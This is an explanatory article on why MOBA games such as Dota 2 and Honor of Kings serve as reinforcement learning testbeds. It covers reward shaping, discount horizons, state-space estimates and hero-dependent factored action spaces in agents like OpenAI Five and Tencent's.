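# Why multiplayer online battle arena games serve as testbeds for AI: hero-based action spaces, partial observability and 1v1 play

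## How a MOBA works and what a testbed is for

A multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA) is a video game in which two sides try to destroy each other's base, with each player controlling one character. The genre grew out of maps that fans built for older strategy games, especially Defense of the Ancients, a 2003 modification of *Warcraft III*. Since at least 2017, AI researchers have used MOBAs to train and test learning agents, which are programs that improve by playing instead of following hand-written rules. The best-known agents play Dota 2 or Honor of Kings. League of Legends, the genre's third large game, has nearly the same rules.

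| Game | Developer | Released | Playable characters | Structure to destroy | Usual length of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Legends | Riot Games | 2009 | 173 | Nexus | 15 minutes to over an hour |
| Dota 2 | Valve | 2013 | 127 | Ancient | 30 minutes to an hour |
| Honor of Kings | TiMi Studio (Tencent) | 2015 | 125 | Crystal | 15 to 20 minutes |

The character counts are recent, and they keep rising as the developers add more.

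### One match, from the draft to the fall of the base

The standard match is five against five (5v5). It opens with a draft, in which each player picks a hero (a "champion" in League of Legends) to control for the whole match. Each hero has its own abilities and statistics. The two teams start from bases at opposite ends of the map, connected by three paths called lanes. At regular intervals, each base sends out small groups of creeps, weak computer-controlled soldiers that march down the lanes and fight any enemies they meet. Defensive towers, or turrets, stand along the lanes and shoot at enemies within range. Between the lanes lies the jungle, where heroes can kill neutral monsters for rewards.

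Early play is mostly about income. In Dota 2, the gold for a creep goes only to the hero who lands the killing blow, so players learn to time that last hit. Heroes also gain experience when enemies die near them, and enough experience raises the hero's level, which unlocks or strengthens an ability. Gold buys items, and the right purchase depends on the opponents. *Honor of Kings Arena* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which presents a research version of the game Honor of Kings, gives the example of a player who buys items that resist magic when facing a mage. A hero who dies returns to its base after a wait, and in the meantime the opponents can collect gold and experience unopposed, so a small early lead tends to grow. Levels and items disappear when the match ends.

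Most heroes have around four abilities. Using one typically consumes mana, a reserve that refills slowly, and starts a cooldown, a period in which the hero cannot use that ability again. Much of the skill in a fight is choosing when to use abilities and in what order. A hero that has just used its strongest ability is vulnerable until the cooldown ends, so a good opponent attacks during that time.

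Each side sees only the area near its own units and buildings, and fog of war hides the rest of the map. An enemy hero who has disappeared from a lane may be killing monsters in the jungle or moving into position for an ambush.

To win, a side has to break through the towers and destroy the main structure in the enemy base. Nothing else decides the match, so a side can lead in kills and gold and still lose. Heroes usually advance behind their own creeps, which draw the towers' fire. In Honor of Kings, the main structure is a crystal that takes no damage while the tower guarding it stands.

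Honor of Kings also has smaller modes. The 3v3 map has a single lane with jungle on either side. In 1v1, each player has one turret and there is no jungle. Researchers use 1v1 to test AI, but Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019) note in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that people mostly use it to practise a hero and play their serious matches in 5v5.

### Hero types and roles

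Honor of Kings sorts its heroes into six types, which Wei and colleagues describe by what each does in a team fight:

- **Tank:** a lot of health and defence, average damage. It stands in front and absorbs attacks.
- **Warrior:** balanced attack and defence, usually just behind the tank.
- **Assassin:** fragile, with very high damage in a short burst. It slips behind the enemy line and kills weakened heroes.
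- **Mage:** fragile, with strong magical damage and abilities that restrict what enemies can do. It fights from the back.
- **Marksman:** high physical damage at long range, also from the back.
- **Support:** middling damage and durability. It strengthens teammates and hampers enemies.

A hero's type is a label that the game's designers give it. Its role is the job it does for its team in a given match, which can differ from its type. For example, a warrior may fill the tank's role by leading the charge and absorbing damage when the team has no tank. Teams also disagree about what a role involves. Human Dota 2 teams usually let their support heroes go short of gold so that other heroes can grow, while the agents that OpenAI (2018) trained gave theirs plenty of gold and experience early on.

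The distinction between heroes and roles matters for claims about transfer, the ability to carry skill from one task to another. Two mages have the same role but different abilities, so an agent that learned on one and can play the other has transferred skill across heroes within a role. Playing a tank as well would require transfer across roles, which is probably harder.

### The reinforcement learning that the agents use

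In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The state is everything true of the game at a given moment. At each step, the agent receives an observation, which is the part of the state its side is allowed to see, and chooses an action such as moving or casting an ability. For the agents discussed here, an observation is mostly a long list of numbers (positions, health, cooldowns), not a picture of the screen. OpenAI's Dota 2 agent acts on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 30 frames per second, so it makes 7.5 decisions a second, or roughly 20,000 in a 45-minute match.

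The policy is the function, here a neural network, that turns observations into probabilities over actions. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it over the whole history of observations instead of the latest one alone, which makes sense in a game where the enemy seen ten seconds ago may now be in the fog. Training searches for the policy that maximises expected discounted reward, which Ye and colleagues write as

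E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Small changes in γ matter a great deal at this pace of play. During one training run in 2018 OpenAI raised it from 0.998 to 0.9997, and the time after which a reward loses half its weight went from 46 seconds to five minutes.

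Researchers want the agent to win, but a reward for winning arrives only once, after thousands of decisions, and gives the agent little information about which of them helped. Designers therefore add smaller rewards during the game. In Wei and colleagues' environment, these cover gold and experience, kills and deaths, damage, and attacks on turrets, in addition to the final win. To test how much the extra rewards help, OpenAI trained a 1v1 Dota 2 agent on wins and losses alone. It reached semi-professional level, but it learned about ten times more slowly than the agent with the fuller reward and ended up weaker. The extra rewards also build the designers' own idea of good play into the agent. Berner and colleagues suspect that their reward influenced their agent's style.

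The agent trains through self-play, against current or past copies of itself. OpenAI's agent played 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against older ones, a mix meant to keep it from settling on a strategy that works only against its current version. It started from random parameters and did not learn from human games. At first the heroes wandered aimlessly, but within hours they were farming and contesting lanes.

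Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. It computes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and gives no further credit for pushing that ratio outside a narrow band around 1. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent neural network that carries information from one time step to the next, so the agent can act on things it no longer sees.

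### OpenAI Five and the Tencent agents

OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 agent that OpenAI trained from June 2018 to April 2019, beat the team OG 2–0 on 13 April 2019. OG had won the 2018 world championship, and OpenAI (2019) called the match the first in which an AI beat the world champions of an esport. The agent had lost its earlier live matches against professionals. The match against OG used a restricted version of the game. OpenAI Five supported 17 of the 117 heroes then available, and OpenAI removed the items that let a player temporarily control several units. Hand-written scripts, not the policy, decided the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities, and also controlled the courier, a unit that delivers purchases. Irpan (2019), writing the day after the match, noted that OG was only about 11th in one world ranking at the time, but thought this hardly mattered, since an agent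 at semi-professional level reaches professional level mostly by training longer. That seems right, and the limited hero pool is the more serious reservation. OpenAI itself had said in 2018 that its hero restriction made the game very different from elite play, where teams draft from the full roster.

Tencent, the company behind Honor of Kings, has built agents for both main modes. Ye and colleagues report that Tencent Solo beat top professionals at 1v1 in 2019. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that the 5v5 agent, which has a pool of 40 heroes, won 95.2% of 42 matches against professionals.

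### What researchers want from a testbed

A testbed is a task on which researchers compare learning methods and find out where they fail. Winning the game is a means to that end. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017), the paper that made that strategy game available for reinforcement learning research, explains why games make good testbeds, and most of its reasons also apply to MOBAs.

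A match ends when one side destroys the other's base, so an agent can be measured by how often it wins, without anyone having to judge the quality of its play. The smaller rewards used in training can't replace this measure, because an agent can collect a lot of gold and still lose. But a win rate depends on the opponent, and winning ninety per cent of games against the bot that comes with the game doesn't show the same level of skill as winning ninety per cent against professionals.

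The task should also be hard enough that current methods have not mastered it, but not so hard that they all fail, because scores cannot separate methods that all win or all lose. Wei and colleagues had both problems when they tested agents against opponents of a single skill level, and they now supply opponents at several levels. Vinyals and colleagues add that the designers of a commercial game make it hard in order to entertain people, so researchers cannot quietly adjust the problem to suit their algorithm. OpenAI Five's developers gave up part of that advantage when they limited the game to 17 heroes and removed awkward items. They had sound engineering reasons for these choices, but their result applies to the reduced game.

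The most valuable property of a testbed for studying transfer is variation that researchers can control, so they can change one thing, hold the rest fixed, and see what stops working. The choice of heroes provides this variation. The 20 heroes in Wei and colleagues' environment give 20 × 20 = 400 pairings of a target hero, which the agent controls, with an opponent hero, all under the same general rules. Researchers also need a fixed version of the game to repeat an experiment, and live commercial games change often. Dota 2 received an update about every two weeks in 2018, and OpenAI moved its agent to a new version eight days before the match with OG.

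Simulation has to be fast because self-play requires an enormous number of matches. MOBAs are at a disadvantage here. According to OpenAI, the Dota 2 engine needs milliseconds to compute a step that takes a chess or Go program nanoseconds.

Finally, a testbed should have skilled people to measure an AI against. MOBAs have millions of ranked players and a professional circuit, and even their built-in bots can be ranked on the same scale as people. The hand-written, rule-based behaviour-tree bot in Honor of Kings plays at about Gold level, the third of eight ranks. Matches against champions attract the most attention. In November 2025, Elon Musk challenged the best League of Legends team to play his company's model Grok 5 during 2026 (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*). It is unclear whether the match took place.

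Such matches are also very small samples. Two games against OG could not show whether some unusual strategy would beat OpenAI Five every time, so OpenAI let the public play against it from 18 to 21 April 2019. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games. OpenAI counted the 3,140 games that opponents abandoned as wins, but the rate is still about 99% without them. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total.

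The agent and the human players in such a contest also differ in how fast they react and how they get information. Berner and colleagues report that their agent reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, while humans typically take about 250. The agent receives all the visible information at every step, while a person has to click around the map to find it. Berner and colleagues doubt that these differences bias the comparison much. The differences matter more in a mode that depends on quick duels, as OpenAI said of its own 1v1 agent, which reacted in 67 milliseconds.

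## How MOBAs compare with board games, Atari and StarCraft

Papers on MOBA agents usually open by comparing the game with older testbeds. Chess and Go are the standard board games. "Atari" means several dozen simple video games, mostly from the late 1970s and 1980s, that researchers run in an emulator. In the strategy game StarCraft II, each player builds bases and commands an army. Most of the table's figures for chess, Go and Dota 2 come from Berner and colleagues, and the Honor of Kings row describes the 1v1 mode that Ye and colleagues and Wei and colleagues used.

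| Game | Decisions per game | Choices per decision | Size of observation | Hidden information | Players | Simulator speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 80 | 35 | About 1,000 values | None | 2 | Nanoseconds per step |
| Go | 150 | 250 | About 6,000 values | None | 2 | Nanoseconds per step |
| Atari | Hundreds to 27,000 | Up to 18 | Four frames of 84 × 84 pixels | Little in most games | Usually 1 | Thousands of frames a second |
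| StarCraft II | Thousands | About 10^8 | Map layers and lists of units | Fog of war | Usually 2 | Faster than real time |
| Dota 2 | About 20,000 per hero | 8,000 to 80,000 | About 16,000 values | Fog of war | 10 | Milliseconds per step |
| Honor of Kings (1v1) | About 3,000 per hero | Over 100 | 491 to 1,600 values | Fog of war | 2 | About 120 samples a second per processor core |

The decision counts are not directly comparable, because the 80 moves of chess and the 150 of Go include both players, while the 20,000 for Dota 2 covers one hero out of ten. The Dota 2 figure also assumes a 45-minute match. The two games against OG lasted 38 and 21 minutes, or about 17,000 and 9,400 decisions per hero. At the same rate, a 5v5 match of Honor of Kings has 7,000 to 9,000 decisions per hero. An Atari agent can make 27,000 decisions in one episode under the usual time limit, so the number of decisions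 alone does not set MOBAs apart.

Simulator speed differs even between the two MOBAs. OpenAI ran its Dota 2 games at about half their normal speed, because the same machines could then run slightly more than twice as many games at once. The research version of Honor of Kings produces 4.34 million samples an hour on ten cores. Since a player makes 7.5 decisions a second, each core runs its game at about 16 times normal speed, or about 8 times if the total includes both players' samples.

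OpenAI's 2018 post and Berner and colleagues' final paper also disagree on several counts.

| Quantity | 2018 post | Final paper |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a chess game | Under 40 moves | 80 moves |
| Valid actions for a Dota 2 hero | About 1,000 | 8,000 to 80,000 |
| Dota 2 observation | 20,000 values | 16,000 values |
| Chess observation | 70 values | 1,000 values |
| Go observation | 400 values | 6,000 values |

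The two chess lengths probably agree, since chess players count White's turn and Black's reply as a single move. The 2018 figure for valid actions leaves out the continuous parts of an action, such as the exact spot to aim at. For the board games, the 2018 post counts roughly one value per square or point, while the final paper counts the input to a program such as AlphaZero, which for Go includes several past positions. As a result, a Dota 2 observation is 50 times the size of a Go observation on the 2018 figures, but less than three times the size on the later ones.

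### Where the estimate of 10^20000 comes from

In *Hierarchical Macro Strategy Model for MOBA Game AI*, Wu, Fu and colleagues at Tencent (2018) put the number of possible states in 5v5 Honor of Kings at 10^20000, against 10^170 for Go. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* repeats the 10^20000 figure as the size of the "state and action space" and compares it with 10^360 for Go. But 10^360 counts move sequences (250 choices at each of 150 moves), so this comparison is between two different quantities.

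The Go estimate is easy to follow. The board has 361 points, each of which is empty, black or white, which gives 3^361 arrangements, or roughly 10^170. For Honor of Kings, Wu and colleagues list the ingredients as ten heroes, at least 2,000 positions and at least ten states. They do not write out the formula, but 10^20000 is the number of heroes raised to the power of positions times states:

10^(2,000 × 10) = 10^20000

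Ye and colleagues calculate their estimate for the 1v1 mode in the same way. Two heroes, 1,000 positions and two states give 2^(1,000 × 2) = 2^2000, or about 10^600.

This formula swaps the base and the exponent. In Go, each point can hold a stone regardless of what the other points hold, so the number of points is the exponent. In a MOBA, the heroes vary independently, and each is in one place and one condition at a time, so the number of heroes is the exponent. Ten heroes with 2,000 × 10 = 20,000 possibilities each give 20,000^10 combinations, or about 10^43, far fewer than in Go. The two heroes in the 1v1 estimate give 2,000^2, or four million.

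The corrected numbers don't give the true size of the game either, because they leave out creeps, turrets, cooldowns, gold and items. They also depend on how finely a researcher divides the map. Positions are nearly continuous, so the choice of grid can produce almost any total. At the map resolution Wu and colleagues give, 130,000 by 130,000, the positions of ten heroes alone make about 10^102 combinations.

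Counts of possible action sequences depend just as much on the assumptions behind them. Wu and colleagues allow ten options at each of 1,500 decisions in a 5v5 match, which gives 10^1500 sequences. A year later, Ye and colleagues calculated 10^18000 for the much smaller 1v1 game by allowing 100 actions at each of 9,000 frames. Their agent acts only about 3,000 times in a match, and counting those decisions instead of frames would reduce the total to about 10^6000.

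Even a correct count of states or actions would be a poor guide to how hard a game is to learn. Balancing a pole on a cart is one of the easiest problems in reinforcement learning, even though it has infinitely many states because the pole's angle and speed are continuous. States that differ slightly usually call for the same action, so what a neural network learns in one mostly applies to the others. OpenAI pointed out in 2018 that most single actions in Dota 2 have little effect, while almost every move in chess or Go matters strategically. A Dota 2 hero that steps in a slightly wrong direction can change course 0.133 seconds later, whereas a Go player can't move a badly placed stone.

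Ye and colleagues' results also count against the size argument. After about six hours of training on a large cluster, their agent beat the game's built-in bot every time, even though the game supposedly has 10^430 times as many states as Go. Large action spaces can still make learning harder, because an agent can waste its training on useless choices. When Wei and colleagues removed the filter that rules out impossible actions, their agent soon settled into poor play. But the total number of action sequences does not measure this exploration problem.

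A more useful comparison would separate the sources of difficulty. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) rates games on observability, state space, action space, sparsity of rewards and number of agents. State space and action space are still measures of size, but the other three describe problems that a finer grid would not create.

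### How far ahead an agent has to look

Sparse rewards are hard to learn from mainly because of the delay between a choice and its reward. Training may have to connect a win to a choice a hero made half an hour earlier, a problem researchers call credit assignment.

The discount factor γ controls how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose that an agent collects the same reward r at every step, forever. Its discounted total is

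r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ)

which is what it would collect in 1/(1 − γ) steps with no discounting. If each step lasts T seconds of game time, those steps cover

H = T/(1 − γ)

seconds, and Berner and colleagues call H the horizon. OpenAI Five makes 7.5 decisions a second, so T is 0.133 seconds. With γ = 0.9993, the horizon is 0.133/0.0007 = 190 seconds. Berner and colleagues give it as 180, and the difference comes from rounding γ.

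Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but later ones count for less. A reward one horizon away counts for about 37% of its value. With a horizon of 190 seconds, a reward ten minutes away counts for about 4%. OpenAI's 2018 post instead gives half-lives, which are about 0.69 of a horizon. Its half-lives of 46 seconds and five minutes correspond to horizons of about 67 seconds and 7.4 minutes.

Earlier agents looked much less far ahead. According to OpenAI, the longest reward half-life was half a second in the paper that introduced PPO and 4.4 seconds in the paper on Rainbow, an agent for Atari games. In many Atari games, a good action raises the score within moments, so an agent can play a long game well while looking only a few seconds ahead. In others, such as Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross several hazards before scoring at all, which made that game a standard test of exploration.

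### Rewards along the way

A three-minute horizon is shorter than a Dota 2 match, so OpenAI used shaped rewards, which are smaller rewards that its agent received during the game. Winning was worth 5 points to each hero on the team. Destroying a tower was worth between 2.25 and 4.5 points, two-thirds of which arrived gradually as the tower lost health. A hero lost 1 point for dying and gained 0.006 for each unit of gold. Killing an enemy hero carried a penalty of 0.6 because the kill also brought so much gold and experience that the designers wanted to reduce the total reward.

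A hero that gained 1,000 gold early in the match collected 6 points of reward, more than it would get for winning. OpenAI subtracted the opposing heroes' average reward from each hero's own, so gold helped only if the other side gained less.

Heroes become far more powerful during a match. One that struggles to kill a single creep at the start may later kill a whole group with one ability. Without a correction, most of the reward would come late, and training would neglect the opening. OpenAI therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning by

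0.6^(t/10)

where t is the game time in minutes. The factor is 0.36 after 20 minutes and about 0.1 after 45. It also makes winning matter more, relative to everything else, as the match goes on.

OpenAI repeated its 1v1 test of rewards at 5v5, training a small agent on wins and losses alone with a horizon of one hour. The agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. TrueSkill ratings are computed from match results, and on OpenAI's scale random play scores 0, a hand-written bot scores about 100, and a side rated about 8.3 points higher than its opponent wins 80% of the time. As in 1v1, the agent needed far more games than one trained with shaped rewards. Berner and colleagues watched it play and found it weaker in the opening but able to coordinate fights late in the match, close to when it received its only reward.

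### The horizon experiment

Berner and colleagues tested whether a longer horizon helps. They took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and resumed its training with several different horizons, with 180 seconds as a control. They started from a skilled agent because they expected long-term planning to appear only in skilled play. They then measured how often each new version beat the original agent. Longer horizons gave higher win rates, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains shrank towards the end of that range.

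They concluded that their training method could assign credit over many minutes. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that the agent was forming twelve-minute plans. A longer horizon also changes the agent's objective. With a 12-minute horizon, a win ten minutes away keeps about 43% of its value instead of 4%, so winning carries more weight against gold and kills. Some of the improvement may come from the reward better matching the real goal of winning.

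Other evidence suggests that very long horizons matter less than one might think. OpenAI Five's horizon rose from 60 to 840 seconds during training. After the match with OG, OpenAI trained a second agent whose horizon never exceeded 360 seconds, and it beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. Berner and colleagues list the increase from 360 to 840 seconds among the changes that turned out to be unimportant.

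Tencent's 5v5 agent had a discount factor of 0.998. If it made a decision every 133 milliseconds, as the 1v1 agent did, its horizon was only about 67 seconds. It still beat professionals almost every time, so shaped rewards can evidently replace much of the need to look ahead. A researcher who wants to use a MOBA to study long-term credit assignment should therefore remove them, or at least report results without them.

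### Whether long games need a hierarchy

Many researchers had expected long games to require hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of the agent sets a longer-term goal, such as taking a particular tower, and another part chooses the individual actions. OpenAI wrote in June 2018 that it had expected this too, but its early results had led it to think that existing algorithms could handle long games if they had enough scale and a reasonable way of exploring.

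Two months later, its agent lost two games at The International, the Dota 2 world championship, after 52 and 46 minutes. Wu and colleagues took these defeats as a sign that the approach had reached its limits. They argued that the agent fought well but managed the wider game badly. They thought it was probably too optimistic to expect a network to work out strategy from individual actions and rewards, and that an explicit model of strategy was necessary.

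Their alternative learned from about 300,000 recorded matches of Honor of Kings. It divided the map into 144 regions and predicted where a hero should attack next and which of 14 major objectives, such as a turret or the enemy base, the player was working towards. A separate network handled movement and fighting. A team of five of these agents won 48% of its matches against human teams from the top 1% of players. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent MOBA Game*, split the job similarly, using imitation of human play for strategy and reinforcement learning for fighting. Their agents won every game against the built-in bronze-level opponent, a much weaker test.

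OpenAI Five's victory over OG in April 2019 showed that a hierarchy was not necessary. The winning agent still chose individual actions with a single policy. The main change since its earlier defeats was much more training, along with a larger network. Tencent's 2020 5v5 agent also learned without a separate model of strategy.

Still, OpenAI's designers supplied some strategy by hand. In training, they assigned each hero to a random lane and, until a randomly chosen time in the match, deducted 0.15 points for every second the hero spent in the wrong lane. Nobody has published a comparison with a hierarchical agent of the same scale, so such an agent might have reached the same level with less training.

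### StarCraft and AlphaStar

Of the games compared here, StarCraft II is the most like a MOBA. It runs in real time, hides most of the map and takes thousands of decisions to finish. But a StarCraft player commands everything on one side, often more than a hundred workers, soldiers and buildings, and has to choose which of them should receive each order, while also running an economy and deciding what to build. A MOBA player gives every order to one hero. Ye and colleagues write that StarCraft tests the control of many units at once, while 1v1 MOBA play tests the detailed control of a single character.

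StarCraft and Dota 2 also make different physical demands on people. Berner and colleagues note that dexterity is usually measured by actions per minute in StarCraft and by reaction time in Dota 2. OpenAI removed the items that let a player control several units, so OpenAI Five's results provide no evidence about commanding an army. In its 5v5 matches, five copies of the network each controlled one hero and had to learn to act together, whereas a single StarCraft player can coordinate a whole army.

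AlphaStar, the StarCraft II agent from the AI company DeepMind, appeared in the same year as OpenAI Five's victory. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, it reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, with all three races (the factions a player can choose) and ranked above 99.8% of rated players. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes it as the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport with no restrictions on the game. It saw the game through a camera view, as people do, and DeepMind tightened the limits on its actions. The two results are hard to rank because OpenAI Five beat a world champion team at a reduced game, while AlphaStar played the complete one.

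 The two teams also trained their agents differently.

AlphaStar learned first from recordings of human games and then from playing against other agents. DeepMind trained these agents in a league, where some trained to beat particular other agents and so expose their weaknesses. In StarCraft, an early attack can beat a player who invests in the economy, a solid defence can beat the early attack, and the investor can beat the defender. An agent that plays only against itself can cycle through these strategies without improving, whereas a league keeps opponents that use each one. OpenAI Five relied on self-play. Its training used human games only to vary the items that heroes bought, with OpenAI randomly substituting items that people usually buy for each hero.

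The agents also handled long-range choices differently. OpenAI scripted item purchases, while AlphaStar learned its build order with guidance from statistics of human games. The agents were otherwise similar in many ways, including their use of an LSTM for memory and their learning methods. Because the games, the use of human data and the choice of opponents all differed, comparing the two projects cannot establish whether a league works better than self-play. That would require training agents both ways on the same game.

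### What each game tests better

Chess and Go are better for studying exact calculation. Their rules are simple, both players see the whole board, and a program can search millions of possible continuations with little compute. OpenAI Five did no such search, which would have taken a lot of compute because the Dota 2 simulator is slow. Atari games are better for learning from raw images with limited compute, and offer dozens of separate tasks. StarCraft II is a better test of running an economy, commanding many units, and choosing a long-term plan before knowing what the opponent is doing.

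MOBAs are better suited to studying transfer because a researcher can change the hero and keep the rest of the game fixed. Switching between Atari games changes the picture, the rules and the goal at once, so a failure to transfer has many possible causes. StarCraft II has only three races, and switching between them changes the whole economy and army.

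## How the choice of hero changes the available actions

When a player switches heroes in Honor of Kings, the buttons stay the same but their effects change. The first skill button may now throw a projectile instead of healing the hero or making it dash forwards. An agent has numbered outputs instead of buttons, and their effects also change with the hero.

Reinforcement learning describes how a game responds to an action with a transition function, P(s′ | s, a). It gives the probability that the game moves to state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. In a MOBA this function depends on the hero h that the agent controls, so it is clearer to write

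P_h(s′ | s, a)

The same action label a can have different effects depending on the hero h. Since the hero stays fixed for the whole match, one could also include h in the state and treat all heroes as a single large problem. The two descriptions are equivalent, and the second shows that one network can in principle play many heroes if its input identifies the hero it controls. The opponent's hero also affects what happens next, but it doesn't change which ability each of the agent's buttons triggers.

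Changing the hero can change which actions are available. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the actions of Tencent's 5v5 agent, including a fourth skill that only a few heroes have. Another button works only if a teammate is playing a hero that lends a skill to allies, so an agent's actions can depend on a teammate's hero as well as its own.

A new hero can also change which parameters an action takes. *Supervised Learning Achieves Human-Level Performance in MOBA Games* (2020), which describes a Tencent agent that learned from human play, sorts each hero's first three skills by whether they need a direction, a target unit or a position on the map. An agent that has learned to combine the first skill button with a direction for one hero may have to combine it with a position for another.

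Two skills that take the same parameters can do different things. For example, one skill aimed in a direction may damage enemies while another moves the hero. Normal attacks also vary between heroes. Wei and colleagues include special values in the observation for the phases of one hero's normal attack and for another hero's strengthened attack. In Dota 2, Earthshaker's Fissure spell raises a long ridge of rock that blocks movement. Berner and colleagues report that their agent had trouble with the spell's geometry and did worse with Earthshaker than with other heroes.

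### OpenAI Five's factored action

People give most commands in Dota 2 in two steps. They choose a command, such as attacking or casting a spell, and then click on a unit or a spot on the ground. OpenAI Five's action has a similar structure. At each step the network chooses a primary action, of which there are at most 30, and three parameters:

- **Delay** has 4 values, one for each game frame before the agent's next decision.
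- **Unit selection** has 189 values, one for each unit that the observation has room for.
- **Offset** has 81 values, which form a 9 × 9 grid of positions around the hero or the selected unit.

This gives

30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080

combinations. A network with a separate output for each would need 1.8 million outputs. By choosing the parts separately, it needs only 30 + 4 + 189 + 81 = 304. This is what researchers mean by a factored action.

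Most of the 1.8 million combinations are duplicates, because each type of primary action uses only some of the parameters. A move needs an offset but no unit, so for a given offset, all 189 unit selections produce the same move. The game ignores unused parameters, and OpenAI left them out of the training update because they would have added only noise.

| Type of action | Example | Parameters used | Variants |
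|---|---|---|---|
| No target | Changing the setting of an item | Delay | 4 |
| Point | Moving | Delay, offset | 4 × 81 = 324 |
| Ward | Placing an item that reveals part of the map | Delay, offset | 4 × 81 = 324 |
| Unit | Attacking | Delay, unit | 4 × 189 = 756 |
| Unit and offset | Shrapnel, a spell of the hero Sniper | Delay, unit, offset | 4 × 189 × 81 = 61,236 |
| Teleport | Using a Town Portal Scroll | Delay, unit, offset | 4 × 189 × 81 = 61,236 |

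The number of available actions therefore differed greatly between heroes. Berner and colleagues counted the actions available at each step of the two games against OG. The average ranged from 8,000 for some heroes to 80,000 for others, although only 8.1 primary actions were available on average. If none of those had used both a unit and an offset, the total could hardly have exceeded 8.1 × 756, or about 6,100. Even the heroes with the fewest actions therefore probably had an action that used both some of the time. This was probably the Town Portal Scroll, which any hero can carry. A hero with a spell like Shrapnel gains up to 61,236 more variants whenever the spell is ready.

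A hero with 80,000 actions doesn't necessarily have ten times as many worthwhile choices as a hero with 8,000, because units often stand close together and many pairs of unit and offset put Shrapnel in nearly the same place. The delay also multiplies every count by four. OpenAI included it to let the agent act on an exact frame, but the agent never learned to use it, and always acting on the first frame worked better. Without the delay, the counts range from 2,000 to 20,000.

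### Why teleporting needed its own output

In the network itself, the unit selection and the offset each have several separate sets of outputs, and the primary action determines which set applies. With a single set for units, the network learned to aim attacks and spells very well but had trouble learning to teleport. Attacks and spells pick out a unit in the current fight, while a teleport usually takes a hero to a different part of the map. Teleports are also rare, so the examples from fights drowned them out in training. OpenAI gave teleporting its own unit selection, and used three sets of offsets: one for positions around the hero, one for placing wards and one for everything else. This brings the number of outputs to

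30 + 4 + (2 × 189) + (3 × 81) = 655

which is still tiny compared with 1.8 million. The case also shows that two actions can take the same kind of parameter and still need quite different skills. Here both actions belonged to the same hero. A change of hero can create the same conflict, for example if one hero's first skill works best on the weakest enemy and another's on the strongest ally.

### Buttons, target units and directions in Honor of Kings

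Agents for Honor of Kings also choose their actions in parts. In Wei and colleagues' 1v1 environment, an action consists of a button, a target unit and a direction. The network chooses among 11 buttons and 8 target options, which are no target, the agent's own hero, the enemy hero, the four nearest creeps and the nearest tower. Movement has two coordinates with 16 values each, and so does the aim of a skill. This takes 11 + 8 + (4 × 16) = 83 outputs, compared with 11 × 8 × 16⁴, or about 5.8 million, for a flat list of every combination. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2024) likewise explain in *Hokoff*, a collection of recorded games for training agents without further play, that this structure avoids representing millions of separate actions.

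The method remains in use. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-guided Pipeline for Distilling Featherweight AI Agents in Mobile MOBA Games*, compress a 3v3 agent so that it can run on a phone. They write that the game has over 22 million possible actions. They list 13 kinds of action, 25 movement directions, 42 skill offsets along each of two axes and up to 39 target units, and the product of these numbers matches their total:

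13 × 25 × 42 × 42 × 39 = 22,358,700

Like OpenAI's 1.8 million, the figure of 22 million counts a move once for every possible target unit, even though a move ignores the target. Nine of the 13 kinds of action are skills. If each skill took a position, which allows more variants than a direction or a target unit, the skills would have 9 × 42 × 42 = 15,876 variants. Adding 25 moves, 39 normal attacks and two ways of doing nothing gives 15,942 actions. That is still far more than in Atari, but about 1,400 times fewer than 22 million.

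*Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) reports one of the first attempts to learn the 1v1 game by reinforcement learning. Its agent had seven actions, four of which could be aimed at any angle. *Parametrized Deep Q-Networks Learning* (2018) also combined a choice from a short list with continuous parameters. The later Tencent agents use fixed grids instead of continuous values, so a single method can handle every part of the action.

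The environment can also aim skills for the agent. In *Mini Honor of Kings* (2024), a lightweight environment in which heroes fight a dragon, the agent picks from a flat list of 13 actions: eight movement directions, a normal attack and four skills. The environment calculates the angle to the dragon and fires any directional skill that way. This makes the problem much easier to learn, but it removes one of the differences between heroes, since the agent no longer has to learn which parameters suit which skill.

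### Masks

Many of the remaining actions are impossible at any given moment. A skill may be on cooldown, or an enemy's spell may have stunned the hero. An action mask removes these choices before the agent picks. Suppose that the network gives option i a score zᵢ, and that the mask mᵢ is 1 if the option is allowed and 0 if it is not. The probability of choosing option i is then

pᵢ = mᵢ exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ mⱼ exp(zⱼ)

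so a forbidden option has probability zero and the others share the rest.

Wei and colleagues supply two masks. The legal-action mask rules out choices the hero cannot make at that moment, such as a skill on cooldown or an offset that the hero's skill does not allow. The sub-action mask specifies which parameters go with each button. For a move, it keeps the movement coordinates and drops the aim and the target unit. OpenAI Five's filters similarly check whether an ability is ready and whether a valid target is nearby. They miss some invalid actions, and an action with an invalid target does nothing.

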